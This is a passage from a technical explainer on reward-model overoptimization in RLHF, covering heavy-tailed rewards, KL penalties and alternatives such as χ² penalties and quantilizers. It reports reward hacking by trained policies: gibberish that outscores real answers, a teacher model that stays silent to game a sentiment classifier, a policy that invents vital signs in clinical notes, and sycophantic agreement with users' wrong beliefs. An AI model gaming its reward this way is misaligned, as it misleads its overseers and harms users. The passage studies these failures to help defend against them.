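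The result for Starling on random tokens is ambiguous. A steady Hill estimate of 0.20 would correspond to a power law of t⁻⁵, but an exponential tail that starts at zero also gives about 0.2 for the top 1% or 2% of scores. Kwa and colleagues give more weight to the results on texts generated by Llama, because the theorems concern rewards under the reference policy, and a chatbot is a far more realistic reference than random tokens. In the earlier post *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty*, they reported that the highest scores they had found in two reward models were below 100.

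### The price of a high-scoring string

Sampling rarely reaches the far tail, so the researchers also ran an automated search that repeatedly changed tokens in a 133-token string to raise Starling's score. The best string scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33 for Llama's texts. Its log-probability under Llama was −1,339.7, so Llama would generate it about once in 10⁵⁸² attempts.

Suppose a policy gives this string 1% of the time and otherwise writes like Llama. Its KL divergence from Llama is about

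0.01 · (log 0.01 + 1,339.7) = 13.35 nats

and its gain in average reward is

0.01 · (2.24 − 0.33) = 0.019

The paper prints a gain of 0.026. That would be correct if Llama's average were −0.33, so the formula is probably missing a minus sign. With either figure, the gain exceeds the penalty only if λ is below 0.002.

For the same 13.35 nats, a policy could always choose from the top 1 in 630,000 responses by reward. If rewards follow a bell curve, those responses average nearly five standard deviations above the mean. Under a heavy tail, the number of nats needed per point of reward falls toward zero as the reward rises, but this string uses more than 500 nats per point.

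However, 13 nats is the KL divergence needed to raise the probability of one exact string. A policy could instead raise the probability of every string that scores at least as high, and the KL divergence would then depend on their combined probability under Llama. If there are very many such strings, the same gain could require much less KL divergence.

### What the measurements leave open

Sampling cannot rule out rare, enormous scores. A sample of 16,000 responses has a 98% chance of missing one that Llama writes once in a million attempts, and a policy could exploit a mistaken score of 1,000 on that response with only a small KL penalty. The automated search could miss it too, because there are more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible token sequences. Kwa and colleagues say they cannot exclude tails heavy enough to cause catastrophic Goodhart in some situations.

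A light-tailed reward also doesn't guarantee a light-tailed error, because the error can be huge while the proxy reward is ordinary. Suppose a response contains disastrous advice with a true utility of −1,000, and the reward model gives it a 2. The error is 1,002, but the reward is not an outlier. Kwa and colleagues mention that heavy tails in the error and in true utility could cancel in this way, but they consider it unusual. Optimization would neither favor nor penalize such a response, because its score is ordinary.

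### Newer reward models

More recent evidence also suggests that reward scores are light-tailed on ordinary text. Zhang, Li and colleagues explain that they had to make rewards heavy-tailed artificially in their 2026 experiments because open reward models often look light-tailed on familiar prompts. The scores from their own 500-million-parameter reward model also looked close to normally distributed. The tail depends heavily on the scale used for the scores, since raising normally distributed scores to any power above 2, as these researchers did, makes them heavy-tailed.

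Deliberate searches have found much larger errors than Kwa and colleagues did. In *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning without a KL penalty to find meaningless text that scores well. They tested two 8-billion-parameter Skywork models, one based on Llama and one on Qwen. The Llama-based model ranked first on RewardBench 2, a newer version of the benchmark. The table shows average scores.

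| Text | Llama-based reward model | Qwen-based reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Answers by OpenAI's GPT-5 | 17.5 | 8.1 |
| Random tokens | −3.4 | −7.9 |
| Gibberish from the first search | 33.6 | 16.9 |
| Gibberish from the second search | 43.8 | 14.8 |

In the second search against the Llama-based model, all 800 samples of gibberish outscored GPT-5's answer to the same prompt. If the scores are log-odds, as they usually are, a lead of 26 points corresponds to odds of more than 200 billion to one that people would prefer the gibberish.

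These errors are very large, but they don't show that the tail is heavy, because the researchers did not measure how often an ordinary reference model would write such text. Scores in the second search were also closely grouped. Among eight samples per prompt, the lowest averaged 42.8 and the highest 44.5, with no sign of enormous outliers.

A search of short strings can miss a flaw. The Llama-based model scored the full 2,048 tokens of gibberish from the first search above 30, but when the researchers cut the gibberish to 1,792 tokens, the score was only about 7. Kwa and colleagues searched only strings of 133 tokens.

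Zhang, Li and colleagues repeated this kind of search against the Llama-based model with a KL penalty at λ = 1. The target reward kept rising with KL divergence, while the score from a second reward model rose and then fell. They describe the rewards as heavy-tailed because the average of exp(s · U) grew faster with s than it would for a bell curve. This does not establish a heavy tail, because the average also grows faster for an exponential tail, which is light, and is always finite in a finite sample. The rewards also came from the trained policy, while the theorems concern rewards under the reference policy. Because the reward model received scrambled text from the start, the penalty could not keep its input close to natural language.

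### Overoptimization with light-tailed errors

Gao and colleagues saw true utility fall under stronger optimization, though it should keep rising if errors are independent of true utility and light enough in the tail. Kwa and colleagues think error and utility are dependent, because the features that earn undeserved reward may also make a response worse. The errors that policies are known to exploit fit this account. For example, ending every summary with a plea for help or filling a legal answer with jargon raises the score but lowers the quality.

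In their example, the reward model makes errors only on responses with a true utility between −1 and 1. These errors are light-tailed and average zero at every level of true utility, yet they still cause overoptimization. The table shows the average true utility of responses whose proxy reward reaches a threshold. For comparison, the second column shows the result if the same errors affected every response.

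| Threshold | Average true utility, errors everywhere | Average true utility, errors only in the middle | KL divergence, errors only in the middle (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.49 | 0.74 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 0.64 | 0.57 | 2.0 |
| 4 | 0.98 | 0.32 | 4.0 |
| 10 | 2.09 | 0.57 | 14.7 |
| 20 | 4.05 | 0.77 | 51 |

With errors only in the middle, true utility rises to 0.74 and then falls by more than half. At a threshold of 1, 42% of the selected responses are good ones that the reward model scored correctly. At a threshold of 4, fewer than 1 in 500 are, because a response with true utility above 4 is much rarer than a mediocre one with a large error in its favor. At higher thresholds, true utility slowly recovers toward its limit of 1.

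The limit of 0 that Kwa and colleagues give would be correct if the size of the errors peaked smoothly at a true utility of 0. For example, if the errors had a standard deviation of 2/(1 + V²), where V is the true utility, the selected responses would have an average true utility of about 0.05 at a threshold of 10, and this average would approach 0 as the threshold rose.

*When is Goodhart catastrophic?* concludes that success with light-tailed errors may be fragile. In the column with errors everywhere, true utility keeps rising only because the reward model overrates excellent responses as often and by as much as mediocre ones.

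Dependence does not always cause a decline. In the bell-curve case of Majka and El-Mhamdi, true utility can keep rising even as the correlation between proxy reward and true utility among the selected responses goes to zero. For example, if utility has a standard deviation of 1 and errors are independent of it with a standard deviation of 0.5, the correlation is 0.89 overall but only about 0.2 among responses with a proxy reward above 10. The correlation never becomes negative in this model, whereas it did for Stiennon and colleagues' most heavily optimized summaries.

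Kwa and colleagues also consider two other explanations. A better search might find heavy tails in open reward models, or OpenAI's reward models might have heavy-tailed errors while open ones do not. Experiments like Gao's could test for heavy-tailed errors directly, because the error is the proxy reward minus the gold reward once both are on a common scale. Dependence seems the more likely explanation for now, since researchers have repeatedly found specific flaws of this kind and have not found a naturally heavy-tailed reward model.

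If dependence is the explanation, a light tail is much less reassuring than the theorems suggest. Kwa and colleagues conclude that the KL penalty in the objective alone cannot explain why RLHF has worked as well as it has.

### Where heavy tails are more likely

Heavy tails are more likely when the reward comes from events in the world than from a reward model. Besides financial returns and wealth, *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty* gives robot sensor errors as an example. Agents trained in physics simulators have also exploited bugs to produce values thousands of times larger than normal. A human or AI judge who rates responses on a scale with no upper limit might be manipulated into giving an extremely high score.

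An agent rewarded for its expected wealth could do best by pursuing a tiny chance of hacking its bank account or causing hyperinflation, since either might leave it with more than $10¹⁰⁰ on paper. Almost all of that figure would be error, because the agent's owner would not benefit in proportion. A trading agent's honest profits are also heavy-tailed, but their extreme values are part of the true utility.

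### Clipping and bounding rewards

Clipping sets every reward above a ceiling to the ceiling and every reward below a floor to the floor. This prevents a very rare response from dominating the average. If rewards range from −1 to 1, changing one response in 200,000 can raise the average by at most 0.00001. The limits must apply to each response's reward, because a limit on the average alone leaves the extreme scores in place.

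Capping a reward model's scores can remove a lot of error with little loss. If the Llama-based Skywork model's scores were capped at 20, gibberish that scored 44 would tie with any good answer that reaches the cap. Under a KL penalty, the optimal policy keeps the reference policy's relative odds between tied responses, so it would still strongly favor the answer that the reference policy is more likely to write.

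The ceiling would also remove the reward for real improvements above 20, even on the two test prompts where GPT-5's answers scored 28.75 and 30.63. Gibberish would still outscore every answer below the ceiling, because clipping can turn a wrong ranking into a tie but can't reverse it.

Researchers who train agents on Atari video games often clip each change in score to between −1 and 1, so a gain of 10 points counts the same as a gain of 1,000. Kwa and colleagues think clipping a reward can be harmless when that reward is not the true goal, but they warn against it when the extreme values are real, as in trading.

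For example, a strategy that gains $1 on 99% of days and loses $200 on the other 1% loses about $1 a day on average. Clipping each day's reward to between −1 and 1 raises that average to 0.98. A strategy that earns $0.50 every day still averages 0.50, so an agent trained on the clipped reward would choose the strategy that loses money.

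## What else can go wrong at small KL, and do other constraints do better?

Clipping rewards removes the extreme scores behind catastrophic Goodhart, but a KL penalty can still fail when every reward lies between 0 and 1. The reference policy may be a poor guide in new situations, or the reward model may be wrong about responses that its training data barely covers. Researchers have proposed more cautious reference policies, better ways to choose which responses people label, and penalties that count rare actions more heavily than KL does.

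### An imitator that cannot rule things out

The reference policy in RLHF is a model trained to imitate people, so a trained policy can stay close to it and still be far from the people. Suppose people never take a certain action, while the imitator and the trained policy both take it 1% of the time. The imitator is good by the usual measure, since KL(people‖imitator) is only 0.01 nats. The trained policy's KL divergence from the imitator is zero, but its divergence from the people is infinite.

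Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, argue that capable agents could exploit this gap. In a situation unlike any in its training data, a careful imitator must give some probability to actions that people would never take, because the data doesn't rule them out. Reinforcement learning can find those actions and make them common. Simple behavior is especially hard to rule out, because a good predictor favors simple patterns. Maximizing reward is simple to describe, because a short program can specify a search for the best actions, even if carrying it out is complicated.

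They prove a version of this for Solomonoff induction, an idealized predictor that averages the predictions of all computer programs and gives each extra bit of program length half the weight. Take any program in the mixture and add an instruction to switch to pursuing reward after some event that has never happened before. If the addition takes Δ bits, the new program has at least 2^(−Δ) times the original's weight. The two programs make identical predictions until the event, so no amount of earlier data can change this ratio. After the event, at least a share 2^(−Δ) of the imitator's prediction therefore matches the reward-seeking policy, which gives

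KL(π‖π0) ≤ Δ · log 2

The theorem as printed has a looser limit, Δ/log 2. Δ counts the bits needed to describe the event, the reward function and a number that sets the target reward, plus a constant. If Δ is 50, the limit is 35 nats for the agent's whole lifetime, or 0.000035 nats per action over a million actions.

More training data helps only by making simple events that have never happened harder to find. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest such event grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. They compare this to self-driving cars, which keep meeting new road conditions despite enormous datasets.

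Utility lies between 0 and 1, so the theorem does not depend on a heavy tail. Pinsker's inequality applies, so a total divergence of 0.02 nats would prevent any large change in average utility. The divergence in the theorem is small only relative to the length of the agent's life. Real language models are also far from Solomonoff induction, and Cohen and colleagues present the result as a warning about increasingly careful and open-minded predictors.

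### A teacher who says nothing

For a practical test, the researchers trained a policy to play a teacher in a written conversation. Mixtral-8x7B, an open language model, wrote the student's lines and also served as the reference. After each student reply, a classifier gave a reward between 0 and 1 for how positive the reply was. Each conversation lasted 256 tokens.

A constant penalty per token was hard to tune because either the policy found a rewarding strategy and the penalty became too small to matter, or the policy never learned anything. The researchers therefore designed a network that cannot exceed a fixed KL budget, which they set to 10 or 20 nats for the whole conversation.

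With a KL budget of 20 nats, the teacher learned to stay silent. The student then said nothing either, and the classifier scored an empty reply as neutral, at 0.5. Empty turns are short, so the policy could collect many of these rewards in 256 tokens. It used much of its KL budget in the first few turns. After several silences, the reference model also predicted silence, so staying silent added little further divergence. With 10 nats, the teacher was silent less consistently. GPT-3.5 Turbo rated the reference model's teaching above the 20-nat policy's in 89% of comparisons and above the 10-nat policy's in 85%.

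In longer conversations with the same total budget, the share of silent turns stayed about the same at 10 nats and rose at 20 nats, even though the average divergence per token fell. Cohen and colleagues therefore advise developers to think in terms of total KL divergence.

A KL limit of 10 nats is loose enough to let a 1-in-22,000 behavior become constant. The researchers doubt that even 1 in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who repeatedly says nothing, so they think the policy is further from the human data than from the model. This is a guess, because the experiment had no human policy to compare with. The experiment also doesn't separate the effect of the imitator's uncertainty from the ordinary weakness of a 10-nat limit. Nor did it test the claim that reward-seeking is itself a simple behavior, since silence would be simple whatever the reward. The clearest finding is that a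 brief early departure from the model can change the rest of a conversation while adding little further KL.

### Small changes that add up

In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) describe another problem, which they found in a simulator of patients with type 1 diabetes. The proxy reward put too much weight on the cost of insulin. A policy trained on it was only a little more likely than the reference to give a slightly smaller dose, but the patients' glucose levels went far outside the healthy range.

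As a simplified example, suppose the reference chooses a low or a standard dose with equal probability, and the trained policy chooses the low dose 60% of the time. The KL divergence is 0.02 nats per dose. Over 1,000 doses, the reference gives about 500 low doses, with a standard deviation of 16, while the trained policy gives about 600. If the effects accumulate, the patient reaches a state that the reference would produce in fewer than one in a billion runs. This change is visible in the total divergence of 20 nats but not in the average per dose.

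Laidlaw and colleagues instead penalize changes in the *occupancy measure*, which is how often a policy visits each state and takes each action there. They prove that almost every penalty based only on action probabilities fails, in some environment, to guarantee an improvement in true reward.

For a chatbot that writes one response to each prompt, the two kinds of penalty are equivalent, because the whole response is a single action. They differ when a language model uses tools or holds a long conversation, since its actions then affect what it reads next.

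### A reward model that is accurate where it was trained

*Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) shows that a reward model can be accurate on the reference policy's responses and still mislead a KL-penalized policy. The paper gives an example with a dataset of 100 comparisons.

| Action | Reference probability | True reward | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|
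| Safe | 50% | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Good | 0.5% | 1 | 0 |
| Bad | 0.5% | 0 | 1 |
| Useless | 49% | 0 | 0 |

There is a 13% chance that the 200 responses in the dataset include neither the good action nor the bad one. In that case, the true reward fits the data no better than a version with these two actions' rewards swapped, so training may produce the swapped version. That version is correct for 99% of the reference's responses, but with a KL penalty at λ = 0.1, the optimal policy under it chooses the bad action 60% of the time. That policy's average true reward is 0.20, compared with 0.26 for the reference.

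How far the reward model's accuracy carries over to a new policy depends on the *chi-squared divergence*, written χ²:

χ²(π‖π0) = (average over π of π(a)/π0(a)) − 1

KL averages the logarithm of this ratio, while χ² averages the ratio itself. If the reward model's root-mean-square error on the reference's responses is ε, its average error on the policy's responses is at most ε · √(1 + χ²). For example, if ε is 0.1 and χ² is 3, the average error is at most 0.2.

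### How χ² limits the gain

The gain in average reward is the reference's average of (π/π0 − 1) · (U − μ), where U is the proxy reward and μ is its mean under the reference. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then gives

gain in average reward ≤ √(Var(U) · χ²)

This requires only that the reward have finite variance under the reference. The power law t⁻³ does, with a variance of 0.75. The next table compares three policies under that tail. The first two come from the heavy-tailed construction, and the third always picks from the reference's top 1% of responses by reward.

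| Policy | Gain in average reward | KL (nats) | χ² | Largest π/π0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewards above 1,000, 0.5% of the time | 7.5 | 0.07 | 25,000 | 5 million |
| Rewards above 1,000,000, 0.0005% of the time | 7.5 | 0.00014 | 25 million | 5 trillion |
| Always the top 1% | 5.5 | 4.6 | 99 | 100 |

KL and χ² rank these policies in opposite orders. A χ² limit below 75 rules out any policy that gains 7.5.

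If the training objective subtracts (λ/2) · χ² from the average reward, the optimal policy is

π*(a) = π0(a) · max(0, u(a) − t)/λ

where the threshold t makes the probabilities add up to 1. An action's probability now grows in proportion to how far its reward exceeds the threshold, instead of exponentially. If rewards have a range of D, this policy makes no action more than 1 + D/λ times as likely as it was. With D = 1 and λ = 0.1, that is a factor of 11, compared with up to 22,000 under KL.

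In Huang's example, the χ² penalty works much better over a wide range of λ.

| λ | Bad action, KL | True reward, KL | Bad action, χ² | True reward, χ² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.31 | 1% | 0.31 |
| 0.2 | 10% | 0.42 | 2% | 0.49 |
| 0.1 | 60% | 0.20 | 3% | 0.48 |
| 0.05 | 99.5% | 0.00 | 6% | 0.47 |
| 0.01 | 100% | 0.00 | 26% | 0.37 |

The same λ doesn't make the KL and χ² penalties equally strong, so it's fairer to compare them each at its best λ. The best result is about 0.42 with KL and 0.49 with χ², and always choosing the safe action would give 0.50.

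The same caution lowers the average reward when a rare action really is excellent. In the earlier three-action example at λ = 0.1, the χ² optimum chooses C only 9% of the time and averages a reward of 0.32, compared with 0.96 under KL. If C turns out to be worthless, the χ² policy still averages 0.23, the same as the reference policy, while the KL policy averages 0.01.

Constraining total variation distance instead of KL does not help. Cohen and colleagues prove that under this constraint, only the actions with the highest proxy reward become more likely, even if the reference policy is perfectly trustworthy. A limit of 0.01 lets the policy move 1% of its probability to the top-scoring action, no matter how rare that action is.

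### Experiments with χ² penalties

Huang and colleagues turned the χ² penalty into a training method called χPO, a one-line change to DPO that replaces log(π/π0) in the loss with π/π0 + log(π/π0). They prove that, given n comparisons, χPO falls short of any policy π′ by at most a multiple of √((1 + χ²(π′‖π0))/n). So it can compete with any policy that the data covers well. Comparable guarantees for DPO depend on how well the data covers every policy DPO might choose.

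The proof assumes that people's choices follow the usual formula based on reward differences, that rewards are bounded, and that the model can represent the optimal policy. The multiple grows exponentially with the range of the rewards. Huang and colleagues also prove that no method can give this kind of guarantee if preferences don't come from a single reward.

They tested χPO on Reddit summaries with a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model. OpenAI's GPT-4o judged how often each policy's summaries beat a baseline.

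| λ | Passes over the data | χPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1% | 50.3% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8% | 3.4% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

At the standard setting of λ = 0.05 and one pass, χPO and DPO performed too similarly to tell which was better. χPO did much better than DPO with a weak penalty or long training, although its quality also fell after four passes at λ = 0.05. χPO stayed much closer to the reference model than DPO did at the same λ, so these results show that χPO is easier to tune, but not that it produces better summaries than a well-tuned DPO.

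Laidlaw and colleagues give a guarantee that holds whenever proxy reward U and true utility V have a correlation ρ above zero on the reference's behavior:

(gain in V)/σ_V ≥ (1/ρ) · [ (gain in U)/σ_U − √((1 − ρ²) · χ²) ]

Here σ_U and σ_V are the standard deviations under the reference, and χ² compares occupancy measures. The part of U that is uncorrelated with V has variance 1 − ρ² in units of σ_U², so it can add at most the square-root term to the proxy gain. Any further gain must come from true utility. With ρ = 0.8 and χ² = 1, a policy must raise the proxy by more than 0.6 standard deviations to guarantee any improvement. The proxy gain cannot exceed 1 standard deviation in this case, so the largest guaranteed improvement is 0.5 standard deviations of true utility.

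That guarantee can be too conservative. Laidlaw and colleagues construct cases in which some policy improves both rewards but the right-hand side is never positive, so the bound is useful only for avoiding harm.

They trained policies on flawed proxies in five environments, choosing the best penalty coefficient for each method. In the traffic simulation, the proxy was average speed, and unpenalized cars learned to block on-ramps so that highway traffic could move faster. In the gridworld, a simple simulated garden, a robot got credit for standing in a sprinkler, where all the tomatoes looked watered. The table gives the median true reward from five runs, in thousands for traffic and glucose.

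| Training method | Traffic | Pandemic policy | Glucose | Chatbot | Gridworld |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | −2.28 | −12.3 | −72.6 | 16.4 | 5.9 |
| No penalty | −57.4 | −29.6 | −599 | 9.2 | 2.4 |
| KL on actions | −1.33 | −12.2 | −73.4 | 16.8 | 6.3 |
| χ² on actions | −1.29 | −12.3 | −74.8 | 16.9 | 6.2 |
| KL on occupancy | −1.25 | −11.7 | −48.9 | – | 6.9 |
| χ² on occupancy | −1.15 | −11.2 | −47.6 | – | 9.2 |
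| Trained on true reward | −0.93 | −2.7 | −43.4 | – | 8.5 |

For glucose control, penalizing occupancy instead of actions mattered far more than replacing KL with χ². Neither action penalty improved on the reference policy, while both occupancy penalties closed most of the gap between the reference policy and training on the true reward. In the pandemic simulation, all the methods remained far short of training on the true reward. The best of them, a KL penalty on states alone, scored −10.2.

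The chatbot is the only language model in the comparison, and its results are weak evidence for χ². Results under the two penalties differ by 0.13, about half the standard deviation between the KL runs. Occupancy penalties are also harder to apply, because they require training a second network alongside the policy to distinguish the policy's behavior from the reference's.

### Rényi penalties

The *Rényi divergence* includes KL and a form of χ² as special cases. For an order α above 1, it is

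D_α(π‖π0) = (1/(α − 1)) · log( average over π of (π(a)/π0(a))^(α−1) )

The Rényi divergence of order α approaches KL as α approaches 1. It equals log(1 + χ²) at α = 2 and approaches the logarithm of the largest ratio between the two policies' probabilities as α goes to infinity. Higher orders give more weight to the largest ratios.

Zhang and colleagues, who tested KL on artificially heavy-tailed rewards, also studied Rényi penalties. Their guarantee assumes that the probability of a reward more than t from its mean falls at least as fast as 2 · exp(−(t/K)^θ) for some constants K and θ. Then

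gain in average reward ≤ C · ( 2^(1/θ) · (D_α + c)^(1/θ) + 2 )

where C is the scale of the rewards and c depends on α and θ. This covers heavy tails such as exp(−√t), for which θ is 1/2, but not power laws. Hölder's inequality, a generalization of Cauchy–Schwarz, gives a finite limit for t⁻³ whenever α exceeds 1.5. Because of the constants, Zhang and colleagues' limit does not shrink to zero along with the divergence. It rules out unlimited gains at small divergence but still allows substantial ones.

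When they repeated their experiments with Rényi orders from 2 to 10, the gold reward usually rose and leveled off instead of collapsing. They saw a similar difference when a policy searched for gibberish that fooled a reward model. But all these runs used λ = 1. For any policy, the Rényi divergence is at least as large as the KL divergence and never falls as α rises, so some of the benefit may come from a stronger penalty. The researchers did not compare Rényi penalties with a range of KL coefficients and leave open how to choose α.

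### Capping the probability ratio

With a limit on the Rényi divergence, the optimal policy drops every action whose reward u(a) is below a threshold t and multiplies the reference probabilities of the rest by (u(a) − t)^(1/(α−1)). As α grows, the exponent goes to zero and this factor approaches 1, so the policy approaches sampling from the top fraction q of the reference's actions in proportion to their reference probabilities.

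This policy is a *quantilizer*. Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed it as a safer alternative to maximizing a utility function that leaves out something people care about. The abstract in MIRI's *New paper* (2015) gives the example of an agent whose goal is to make money on the stock market, whether or not it causes a crash.

No action becomes more than 1/q times as likely, so for any harm measured by a number that is never negative,

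average harm under the quantilizer ≤ (1/q) · average harm under the reference

Suppose the reference causes a disaster once in a million attempts. A quantilizer with q = 1% can make the disaster at most 100 times as likely, or once in 10,000 attempts. Its KL divergence from the reference is 4.6 nats, but another policy with the same divergence could cause the disaster 38% of the time. The quantilizer's guarantee makes no assumption about the reward model's errors, but it does require a reference that rarely does harm, because a 100-fold increase in a common harm would be unacceptable.

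A quantilizer also limits improvement. With q = 1%, it can do no better than the reference's best 1% of responses, even if the reward model is perfect. The cap on how much more likely an output can become must apply to the whole sequence of actions, because an agent that picks from the better half of its options at each of 20 steps can make some sequences about a million times as likely as they are under the reference.

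Best-of-n sampling, which caps the ratio at n, is the most similar method that researchers have tested widely on language models. Its cap bounds the harm but doesn't prevent overoptimization.

### A reference that asks for help

Cohen and colleagues propose to keep the KL penalty and change the reference. Their *pessimistic imitator* keeps a set of models that remain plausible given the data, and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them gives it:

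ν(a) = lowest probability of a under any plausible model

If three plausible models give an action probabilities of 5%, 2% and zero, the pessimistic imitator ν gives it zero. When the set of plausible models includes the correct model of the trusted people, ν(a) is never higher than the probability that those people would take the action. KL(π‖ν) is then at least as large as KL(π‖people), so a limit on divergence from the imitator also limits divergence from the people. The set can be large enough to include the correct model with any desired probability below 1.

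When the models disagree, these lowest probabilities add up to less than 1. With the remaining probability, the agent asks a person for help. It may ask often in unfamiliar situations, but requests eventually become rare, because the sum over time of the cube of the asking probability is finite. The constraint would also block unfamiliar actions that are better than anything people do. Nobody has tested the method on a language model, because computing the set of plausible models is intractable. Cohen and colleagues suggest using an ensemble of models as a possible first step, but they hesitate to recommend this where mistakes could be catastrophic, because the ensemble might leave out an important possibility.

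### Collecting labels where the policy will go

Envelope sampling improves the reward and leaves the penalty and the reference unchanged. In *How to post-train on a surrogate*, Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026) assume that a developer has a cheap but flawed judge and can afford expert labels for only a few responses. The developer uses the labels to correct the judge before the final training run. If the developer samples the responses to label from the reference model, the sample will usually miss rare responses that the judge overrates.

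The researchers prove that, on the penalized objective, the final policy falls short of one trained on the true reward by at most

(1/(2λ)) · M · Var(V − U′)

where U′ is the corrected reward. The variance of the remaining error is over the responses chosen for labeling. M is the largest ratio between the probability of a response under a policy that training might produce and its probability of being selected for labeling. The way to keep M small is to give every response a reasonable chance of selection if some plausible policy would produce it often.

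The *envelope* distribution does this. For each response, it takes the highest probability under any policy that might result from a plausible correction of the judge, then rescales these probabilities to sum to 1. In practice, the developer trains a policy against the uncorrected judge, samples from it, keeping rarer responses more often than common ones, and sends the kept responses to experts.

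In one experiment, Qwen3-4B wrote clinical notes from doctor-patient conversations. The judge, based on Qwen3-8B, rewarded complete notes, so it overrated notes with invented vital signs. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra stood in for the expert. For each method, the researchers labeled just eight notes and used another model to rewrite the judge's instructions.

| Model | Three or more invented vital signs | Quality, rated by the stand-in expert |
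|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1.6% | 0.651 |
| Labels on the reference's notes | 19.8% | 0.563 |
| Labels on envelope notes | 1.0% | 0.658 |

Envelope sampling prevented the damage, but quality rose by only 0.007 over the untrained model. The judge's completeness score rose much more in both trained versions.

A second experiment used 58 trivia questions where the user had stated a wrong belief and the judge rewarded agreement. The model could choose only the correct answer or the user's, so the researchers could calculate the penalized optimum exactly. The model was wrong 3.1% of the time before optimization and 37.7% after it was optimized against the uncorrected judge. Correcting the judge with 256 labels left the error rate above 33% when the labeled answers came from the original model, but brought it down to 2.1% with envelope sampling. Labeling all 116 possible answers at least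 once took about 450 draws from the envelope and more than 14,000 from the original model.

The theory assumes that both the true reward and the corrected reward lie within a limited distance of the original judge, which developers usually cannot verify. It also assumes that training reaches the exact penalized optimum. The method requires an extra training run or another way to sample from the envelope, and the labels help only if the correction generalizes beyond the few responses the experts see. Unlike a stronger penalty, the method doesn't discourage the policy from giving rare responses that really are good.
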